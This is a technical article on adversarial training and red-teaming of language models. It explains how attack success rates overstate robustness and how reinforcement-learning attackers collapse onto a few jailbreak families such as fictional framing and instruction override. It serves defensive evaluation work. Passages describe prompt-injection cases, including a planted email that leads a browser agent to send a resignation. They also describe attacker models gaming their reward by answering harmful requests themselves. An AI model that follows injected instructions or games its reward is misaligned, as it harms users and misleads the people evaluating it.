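# Attacker Mode Collapse and False Confidence in Adversarially Trained Defenses

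## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes an AI system harder to attack by collecting inputs that make it fail and training it on them until it stops failing. In a recent example from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker, itself a language model, found a trick called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the attacker writes text that imitates the target model's own step-by-step reasoning. The trick worked more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1. OpenAI then trained later models on attacks from this attacker and its successors, and the trick worked less than 10% of the time on GPT‑5.6 Sol, the company's newest model in July 2026.

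It is less clear what the drop shows. GPT‑5.6 Sol may have learned to disregard instructions from anyone who lacks the authority to give them, however the instructions look. Or it may have learned to spot this one disguise. Either would take the figure from 95% to below 10%, and yet someone who arrives with a different trick gets nowhere in the one case and may walk straight in in the other. (OpenAI ran other tests too, so its case for the model doesn't rest on this figure alone.)

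The attacker in such work can be a program, a model or a person. The defender is the system under attack, including any training or filter meant to protect it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the intent of its user or developer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

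### The min-max objective

The standard mathematics comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that such pairs come from. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ often contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some small amount, so that a person would hardly notice the difference. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Read from the inside out, the formula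 takes the highest loss that any allowed change can cause for each input, averages it over the data, and minimizes that average over $\theta$.

The "max" is appealing because if the loss is small for the worst allowed change, it is small for every allowed change, and no allowed attack will fool the model. That would guarantee protection against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

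The trouble is that developers usually can't compute the maximum. They run some particular attacker and use whatever it finds. The fast gradient sign method, for example, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, pulls the result back into the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues describe both as attempts at the inner maximum. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, spelled out what the substitution does. Write $f(\theta,x,y)$ for the altered input that the chosen attacker produces. The quantity that developers really minimize, and really report, is then

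$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,\, f(\theta,x,y),\, y)\Big]$$

Since $f$ returns one allowed input, the loss on that input can equal the maximum but never exceed it. Sampling noise aside, a test against one attacker can therefore make the defender look safer than it is, but not less safe, whereas an ordinary test on fresh data can err in either direction by chance. This is how an attacker with a narrow repertoire inflates a robustness estimate.

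How much this matters depends on how close the attacker gets to the maximum loss, and for images there was some reason to think it gets close. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

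Nobody has a comparable result for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that gradient methods are unreliable because the space of prompts is vast and discrete, and small changes in wording can affect a model's behavior unpredictably. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their online human competition collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, but it still shows that the automated search had not found the strongest attacks.

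### Threat models

The set $\mathcal{S}$ has a precise definition for images, but for a language model that reads email and runs code, someone has to write the rules in words. These rules form a threat model, which states the conditions under which a defense is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

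The adversary's goal might be any wrong answer or one specific wrong answer. Its knowledge can range from full access to the model's parameters to seeing only the text the model returns. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows how the defense works, because designs leak and a defense that depends on secrecy then fails. $\mathcal{S}$ describes only the adversary's capabilities. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a set of files without special privileges, and they reject any attack that exceeds these limits.

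A threat model also limits what counts as a break. If a developer claims resistance to pixel changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim. A result measured under one set of conditions may also be a poor guide to results under another. VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a setting where the model operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and by the 200th attempt the breach rate was 78.6%.

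### Attack success rate

Most robustness claims about language models rest on an attack success rate (ASR), and the name covers at least two quantities. Per attempt, the ASR is the share of individual attacks that work. Per test case, it is the share of cases in which at least one attack works, where a case is typically one harmful request or one scenario with a goal for the attacker. The per-case figure depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so it means little without the number of attempts, $k$. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give, slightly simplified, success within $k$ attempts over $n$ cases is

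$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the first } k \text{ attempts on case } i \text{ succeeds}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose every attempt on a case succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success is then $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$ this comes to 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

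*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one. We can't tell from the two percentages whether the gap reflects a better method or the 391 extra tries.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. With a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rate at a hundred is much lower, perhaps because some cases are far harder than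 others, or perhaps because later attempts mostly repeat earlier ones that failed. The three figures fit either explanation. If the second is right, a more inventive attacker could have succeeded more often with the same number of attempts.

Per-attempt and per-case success rates are both valid, but they can give very different impressions of the same defender. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both for an automated attacker named Shade. In cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection (where the instructions sit in third-party content such as a web page), individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The per-case figure is more relevant to someone worried about a determined attacker. The measure can vary even within one project. OpenAI averages over all attempts when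 it charts its models' progress against GPT‑Red, while Wallace and colleagues, in one of their experiments, count a test instance as broken if any attack on it succeeds.

Comparisons between kinds of attack have the same problem. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, one kind of attack had at most three versions per case, while the others had up to fifteen combined. More versions give more chances to succeed, so the benchmark also compares the two groups using the same number of attacks per case.

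Another program, called the judge, usually determines whether an attack has worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for stock refusal phrases, and counted a response as a success if it had none, gave these attacks a 96.0% success rate. A language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing gave them 2.7%. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but provided no harmful help.

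### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack comes from a fixed list that a tester can run unchanged against any defender. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, adds that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model.

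Static attack lists presumably remain popular because they are easy to run and repeat. But they consist of attacks that worked on earlier systems, and a developer may well have trained on those attacks or similar ones. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and consider a test that uses only such attacks to be of very limited use.

Attack success rates (ASR) can be much higher under adaptive attacks than under static ones. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, reported a 2% ASR on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with an automated search that revised its attacks based on the results. They tested twelve defenses, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against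 most of them, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for the majority.

### Training an attacker, and the cycle of attack, patch and retest

Adaptive attacks used to need an expert for each defense. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes rather than by showing it correct answers, automates part of that work. The attacker model writes a batch of candidate attacks, the defender responds to each one, and a judge scores the responses. Training then updates the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring attacks, and others like them, more likely. If two attacks in a batch of ten succeed, the next batch will tend to resemble those two. After many rounds, the attacker may be very good at beating this defender.

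The method suits attacks on agents because success often comes only after a long series of actions, such as opening an inbox, reading a message and sending a reply. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for using it. Its attacker can also test a proposed injection in a simulator, which runs the defender on it and returns a full record of the defender's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before committing to a final attack.

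The attacker finds an attack that works, the developer trains the defender on it, and the attacker tries again. OpenAI describes running this loop for its Atlas browser agent. After a new class of attacks succeeded, it trained a new model and released it to all users. The company also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

Successful attacks thus serve as both training data for the next defender and test data for evaluating it. A careful developer keeps the two sets separate. For instance, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT‑Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half, along with human-written attacks and whole domains held out of training. Such a split guards against mistaking memorization of particular attacks for robustness, but it can't reveal weaknesses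 to attacks that the attacker never generates, because both halves come from the same attacker.

Once a developer has trained on an attack, rerunning that attack amounts to a static test, even if the attack was originally adaptive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that if a defense changes after an evaluation, an adaptive attack must account for the new defense. They compare a final adaptive attack to test data that a developer uses only at the end.

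## What attacker mode collapse is

Attacker mode collapse means that an attacker concentrates on one or a few attack families while other families would also succeed. An attack family is a set of attacks that use the same technique, such as placing a harmful request inside a piece of fiction, so an automated attacker can write thousands of differently worded attacks that all belong to one family. The name isn't settled: *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for an attacker that keeps reusing the same strategies, while *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "diversity collapse".

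### Counting attack families

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) studies whether training makes language models stick to a single way of solving each mathematics problem. Its definition of this behavior also applies to attackers if "solution strategy" is replaced with "attack family".

Fix a defender and a harmful request. The attacker gives some probability to every attack it might write. Keep only the valid attacks that succeed, group them by family, and let $q(z)$ be the share that belongs to family $z$. The effective number of families is then

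$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{z} q(z)\,\ln q(z)\Big)$$

If five families are equally common, this comes to 5. If one family makes up 90% of the successes and four others share the rest equally, it comes to about 1.6. An attacker that uses a single family scores 1.

Yu and colleagues say that collapse occurs when training substantially shrinks this number by suppressing strategies the model initially used with non-negligible probability. They track the ratio of the current number to the initial one. A language model rarely loses a strategy outright, because it generally leaves at least a little probability on every strategy, so collapse is a matter of degree. They therefore speak of partial collapse only relative to a threshold that the researcher sets in advance.

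The change is to use the number of live families as the baseline. A family is live if a competent attempt in it would succeed against this defender more often than some stated rate. This baseline is better because an attacker may be narrow before anyone trains it, and people who rely on a defense care about every technique that would get through, including those this attacker never used. The attacker has collapsed if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is far below the number of live families. Testers can't find the number of live families from the attacker's own output alone, so they also try other attacks and measure technique coverage, the share of families on a stated list for which they found at least one working attack.

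Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give an idea of what collapse looks like in numbers. They trained one attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. When they instead trained one model to play both attacker and defender, so that the defense kept changing, no tactic exceeded 30% and the effective number was 4.6. (These figures cover all attacks, whether or not they succeeded.)

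The definition applies to one attacker at a time. *SEMA* (2026) describes a training method whose attackers each settle into a fairly narrow style that varies between training runs. Attacks pooled from 14 such attackers had an average diversity score of 0.38, between those of two other attack methods, X-Teaming (0.466) and ActorAttack (0.288). A developer who trains a defense against only one of the 14 gets much less variety than the pooled score suggests.

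### Tokens, wording and technique

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can lose variety in its choice of the next token, in the wording of whole attacks, or in the technique behind them. The three losses need not occur together. If every attack belongs to exactly one family, the total uncertainty about what the attacker will write splits exactly into two parts, as in Yu and colleagues' decomposition:

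$$H(\text{attack}) = H(\text{family}) + H(\text{attack}\mid\text{family})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the sum inside the exponential above, including its minus sign. The first term measures variation in the choice of technique, and the second measures variation in how each technique is carried out. The first can fall to zero while the total stays high, as long as the attacker phrases its one technique in enough different ways.

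Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* when they tried to stop an attacker from narrowing its range of attacks. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4.1, each for 200 steps. The first copy got no remedy. The second earned a bonus for keeping its next-token choices uncertain in the opening words, where the attacker commits to an approach. They trained the third with a method that rescales the updates to hold token entropy steady. Each copy then wrote eight attacks per harmful request.

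| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means less word overlap) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher means more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the attacks share. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The bonus increased variety by all three measures. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the first and third copies almost always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel. The second also proposed documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work. They judged this extra variety to be superficial because the second copy was still placing the harmful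 request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

That verdict depends on how one defines a family. A consultant's credentials and a crime novel could count as separate techniques on a different list. Published lists range from seven families to the 397 fine-grained strategies that Song and colleagues use for evaluation, and a longer list generally yields a higher count from the same attacks. One practical test is whether a defense that has learned to block one attack still lets the other through. *Auto-RT* (2025) comes close to this with a measure called defense generalization diversity, which builds defenses from the attacker's first round of strategies, lets the attacker try again, and records the success rate. The test is imperfect, since a defense that generalizes well will make two families look like one, but it ties the count to what a defender would have to learn.

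Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's token choices more random, probably won't fix mode collapse. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that such settings mostly change a text's form rather than its content. They tested stories and dialogue, but there is little reason to expect attacks to behave differently.

An attacker can also lose diversity within its strategies. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker can use many named strategies and still recycle the same persona, framing and output format within each. This isn't collapse by the definition above, but it may still leave a defender with poor training data.

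### Problems that resemble collapse

A low attack success rate may reflect a robust defender or a narrow attacker, but there are other possibilities.

The attacker may just carry out attacks badly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models stripped of their refusal training, on the theory that an uncensored model would attack well. One of these succeeded on 14.1% of requests with a single message, compared with 72.5% for a model of similar size that they had trained to attack. Weak attackers like this can still be varied, since trying many techniques badly takes no skill. An attacker may also attempt ten families of techniques but carry out only one well. Its successes are then narrow even though its attempts are varied, and better execution would help it more than new techniques.

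The attacker may fail because of gradient masking in the defender. The loss then gives a gradient-based search no useful direction, so the search misses successful attacks that are nearby.

An attacker may also earn its reward without attacking. Liu and colleagues trained attackers to rewrite seed requests while preserving their intent. The attacker trained against a fixed defender kept its success rate high, but its rewrites became markedly less faithful to the seeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, so the researchers gave no prompt reward to messages with formatting typical of answers, such as code blocks and numbered lists. The definition includes only valid attacks because invalid ones can also be varied or repetitive, and a measure of spread that counts them is a poor guide to the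 attacker's range of techniques.

Finally, the defender may forget how to block one family of attacks after training for a long time on another. This can happen in the same project as collapse. Rerunning old attacks will reveal forgetting, because they start to work again, but not collapse, because the missing families were never among them.

### One universal attack, and a thousand paraphrases

Suppose one family succeeds 95% of the time against some defender and two others succeed 60% and 50% of the time. An attacker optimized only for success does best by using the first family every time. It has still collapsed under the definition, which concerns what its attacks leave untested, because the two other families also work. If those two never succeeded, there would be only one live family and no collapse. The same attacker, writing the same attacks, can therefore count as collapsed against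 one defender and not against another.

Real models seem to be vulnerable to many families of attack. In Song and colleagues' study of successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten most common strategies for each model made up only about half of all strategy uses (47% to 55%), and the leading strategies differed between GPT-5-mini and the other two. A high success rate is not evidence that an attacker has explored these families widely, because a narrow attack can also succeed very often. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that a method called Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, on a scale where the most varied methods reach about 0.8. TreeAttack explored more broadly but succeeded only 11.0% of the time.

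The opposite case is an attacker that writes a thousand paraphrases of one template. They all belong to one family, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, but common measures can make them look varied. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set described somewhat different situations, and the other contained near-identical paraphrases. A word-overlap score rated the paraphrases as more diverse (0.593 against 0.486), while an embedding-based score ranked the sets correctly. In Tevet and Berant's tests, embedding-based measures also beat word overlap at detecting variety of content, but people did substantially better than any automatic measure.

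### Measures of spread

Most studies of attackers rely on embedding distance. Give each of $n$ attacks an embedding $v_i$ and average the distance over all pairs:

$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The near-duplicate count is the number of attacks whose cosine with another attack on the same request is above a cutoff, such as 0.95. Family entropy is the entropy term in the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$, often divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1.

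None of these measures captures technique directly. Embedding distance depends far more on the harmful request than on how an attacker pursues it. Song and colleagues built pairs of prompts from 50 requests and found, with one embedding model and one list of strategies, an average cosine similarity of 0.717 when both prompts shared a request and a strategy. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. So if a tester pools attacks on many requests, even one repeated template will look varied. An attacker called ADV-LLM had an average distance of 0.305 across all requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. After the researchers removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request, that distance fell to 0.004.

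Comparing attacks on the same request avoids most of this problem but makes rewording matter more. A paraphrase may fall below a similarity cutoff of 0.95 and so not be counted as a near-duplicate, and it raises the average distance without adding a technique. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly objects that rewarding attackers for embedding distance need not produce variety in attack style.

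Attack length also distorts measures of attack diversity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the BGE embedding model, average cosine similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, although the authors and topics stayed the same. Another embedding model, mpnet, showed almost no such effect. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the effect to the content of longer texts rather than length itself, because embeddings bunch together much more when a longer text mixes unrelated content than when it merely repeats itself. Under either explanation, if an attacker's messages grow during training, their embeddings may draw closer together without any change of technique. Length also affects some word-based measures. *Evaluation of Text Generation*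 (2020) notes that the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total, tends to fall as a text gets longer.

Family entropy avoids these distortions only if the labels are accurate. It also depends on which families are on the list, and when a message is labeled with one technique, any others in it are not counted.

### Tava's three training runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing from one training update to the next. The experiment aimed to reproduce Bullwinkel and colleagues' findings with a different defender and safeguards against unstable training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both freely downloadable.

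Each training round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. In each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. It received a reward of 1 for each attack that drew an answer a classifier judged harmful, and 0 for the rest. The defender's update trained it to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given, and to keep answering harmless requests. Tava ran the procedure three times, for 12 rounds each.

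To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every attacker update. These were development requests, which researchers use to monitor training. For each request $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between valid attacks after $u$ updates, computed as above. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares it with the distance before training:

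$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Each distance is between attacks on the same request, so a mix of topics can't inflate the result.

Before training, Tava fixed a criterion for reduced diversity. The ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective, meaning that its first-attempt success rate was at least ten percentage points higher than before training and no more than 5% of its attacks were invalid. These conditions keep weak and cheating attackers from being counted as collapsed, although the validity filter checked only an attack's length and whether it opened with a refusal. No run met the criterion after round 4 or round 8, but all three met it after round 12.

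| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Length-matched ADR (95% interval) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 0.68 (0.54–0.751) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) |
| First-attempt success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Attack length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 4.5%, 21.2% | 3.0%, 19.2% | 0%, 13.0% |
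| Hypothetical framing, share of successes at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The ADR declined unevenly. In Run 1 it jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in Run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. Run 3 began at 1.01 and then fell. Someone who checked only the first few updates of Runs 1 and 2 would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied. The attacker's success rose over the same period, measured against the original defender to separate the attacker's progress from the defender's. By the end, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on every request in all three runs.

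Length accounts for some of the decline. The embedding model belongs to the BGE family, which Liu and Shu found sensitive to length, and even before training, longer attacks lay closer together than shorter ones. Tava therefore added a length-matched ADR, which compares attacks only with others of similar length. Its final values were about 0.7, and all three intervals extended slightly or moderately above 0.75, so they don't clearly meet the original criterion, though they are clearly below 1. Run 2 is perhaps the best evidence that the narrowing is real, since its attacks grew by only 16% and its ADR fell as much as in the other runs.

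Embedding spread doesn't measure variety of technique, so Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Pooled over the runs, hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 0% of the untrained attacker's successes to 14% in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. This rise was largely a switch from one dominant family to another, because the untrained attacker already drew 65% of its successes from format transformation, which asks for the content as, for example, a translation, a list or code. Calculated from the pooled shares, the effective number of families was about 2.2 before training, 3.8 in the early updates and 3.0 at the end. The first figure is uncertain because the untrained attacker had only 20 successes.

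In Run 1, hypothetical framing supplied 79% to 85% of successes over the last four updates, and the family entropy corresponds to an effective number of about two families, so the attacker had collapsed, or nearly collapsed, onto one technique. Run 3 ended with its successes spread over hypothetical framing (32%), contextual manipulation, which builds a harmless-looking backstory (30%), format transformation (19%) and instruction override, which tells the model to ignore its rules (17%). Yet the two runs had the same final ADR. The loss of diversity in Run 3 may have been mostly in wording. Or the attacker may have used one technique for each request but different techniques for different requests. That would spread out the family shares, which pool all 96 training requests, but still lower the ADR, which is measured within each request.

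The family labels are rough, and nobody checked them. A program gave each attack the label whose short description was nearest in embedding space. It used the same embedding model as the ADR, so the labels aren't independent evidence.

The decision to stop also depended on the data. Tava ended training after round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had just dipped clearly below 0.75. The ADR had recovered from such dips before, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in Run 1. The final figures may therefore be somewhat low, and the intervals don't account for this. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and Tava never scored the 208 AdvBench requests set aside for the final test.

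The experiment also had no comparison run with a frozen defender, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the narrowing. The result from Liu and colleagues hints that a changing defender may slow it, although their attacker and defender were a single model. A frozen defender would also have helped explain the shift between families. Format transformation may have faded because the attacker came to neglect it or because the defender learned to block it. The old technique would still work only in the first case, but Tava didn't try it on the final defenders.

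## Why attackers trained by reward converge on a few tricks

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow an attacker even when nothing goes wrong, because the usual objective pays for success and contains no term for variety. Suppose that each attack family $z$ has an average reward $R(z)$ against the current defender, and that all attacks within a family are equally good. If the attacker chooses family $z$ with probability $\pi(z)$, its expected reward is

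$$J(\pi)=\sum_z \pi(z)\,R(z)$$

Suppose fictional framing earns a reward of 0.9, translation 0.8 and claims of authority 0.3. An attacker that uses all three equally earns 0.67 on average. Moving one percentage point of its attacks from translation to fictional framing adds 0.001 to that average. Because $J$ is linear in the probabilities, each further point moved adds the same amount. The attacker earns the most, 0.9, when it uses only fictional framing.

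The same holds for any number of families, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Collapse is therefore the correct solution to the problem the developer set, and a better optimizer would only bring the attacker closer to it.

Ties are an exception. If fiction and translation both earned 0.9, every mixture of the two would be equally good. But training tends to pick a winner anyway, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show. They analyze an idealized learner that keeps one score per option, converts the scores to probabilities and adjusts them smoothly in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. For any two options $i$ and $j$,

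$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)}=\pi(i)\,A(i)-\pi(j)\,A(j)$$

where $A(z)=R(z)-J$ is the advantage, the amount by which an option beats the current average. The equation multiplies each advantage by the option's current probability. If two families are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

Collapse onto a few equally rewarded attacks requires some worse attacks for comparison, and the effect weakens as those disappear. If every attack earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and training would not change the attacker. Sinha and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. Still, most attackers produce plenty of failed attacks for comparison, at least early in training.

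The attacker may not converge on the most effective family. Suppose that the attacker in the example starts with 5% fiction, 60% translation and 35% claims of authority. Its average reward is 0.63, so the advantages are 0.27 for fiction and 0.17 for translation. Multiplying each advantage by the family's probability gives about 0.01 for fiction and 0.10 for translation, so translation extends its lead even though fiction works better. In the idealized equation, fiction would eventually catch up, because translation's advantage shrinks toward zero as it takes over. But a real attacker learns only from the attacks it happens to write, and training may well end before fiction catches up.

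Sinha and colleagues also tested a learner on a small grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The learner found both endpoints early, but by the end nearly all of its samples went to the one with 35 paths. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its endpoint appeared in the batch, the learner kept reaching both endpoints in comparable numbers. A grid is very different from a jailbreak, but an attack family with many possible wordings has a similar advantage over one with few.

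### Adding a penalty for straying from a reference model

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The full objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_z \pi(z)R(z)\;-\;\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

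The solution takes a few lines, given in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(z)$ and set the result to zero:

$$R(z)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\ln\pi(z)$ gives $\ln\pi_0(z)+R(z)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every family. Exponentiating then gives

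$$\pi^*(z)\;\propto\;\pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\big(R(z)/\beta\big)$$

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

The optimal attacker thus keeps some probability on every attack family that the reference model used, and the amount depends on $\beta$. If the three families in the example have equal reference probabilities, the optimal attacker uses them with the following probabilities.

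| | Fiction (0.9) | Translation (0.8) | Authority claims (0.3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| β = 0.5 | 47% | 39% | 14% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0.0005% | 0.89 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

Fiction's reward is higher than translation's by the same small amount, 0.1, in every row. But the ratio between their shares is $\exp(0.1/\beta)$, which is about 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. The paper gives 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$, at which the ratio would be $e^{100}$.

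*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does. That is true if collapse means that options vanish completely. But in the table, claims of authority make up only about one attack in 185,000 at $\beta=0.05$, which is too rare to be of much use for training or testing a defense.

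A more serious complication is that the example assumes all attacks in a family are equally good. Suppose instead that each attack either always works or never does, and that families differ only in how many of their attacks work. All the working attacks then tie with a reward of 1. For small $\beta$ the shares in the example would settle near 45%, 40% and 15%, so the attacker would not collapse onto one family. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the optimum keeps equally rewarded outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. So if the reference model wrote working fiction attacks a hundred times as often as working translations, the optimal attacker would too, and lowering $\beta$ wouldn't make its attacks more varied.

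However, training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal spread over all valid outputs but can learn to produce the same valid output nearly every time. When $\beta$ is small, any gain in the share of valid outputs matters more than staying close to the reference model, so the paper predicts, qualitatively, that training will drift toward the repetitive solution.

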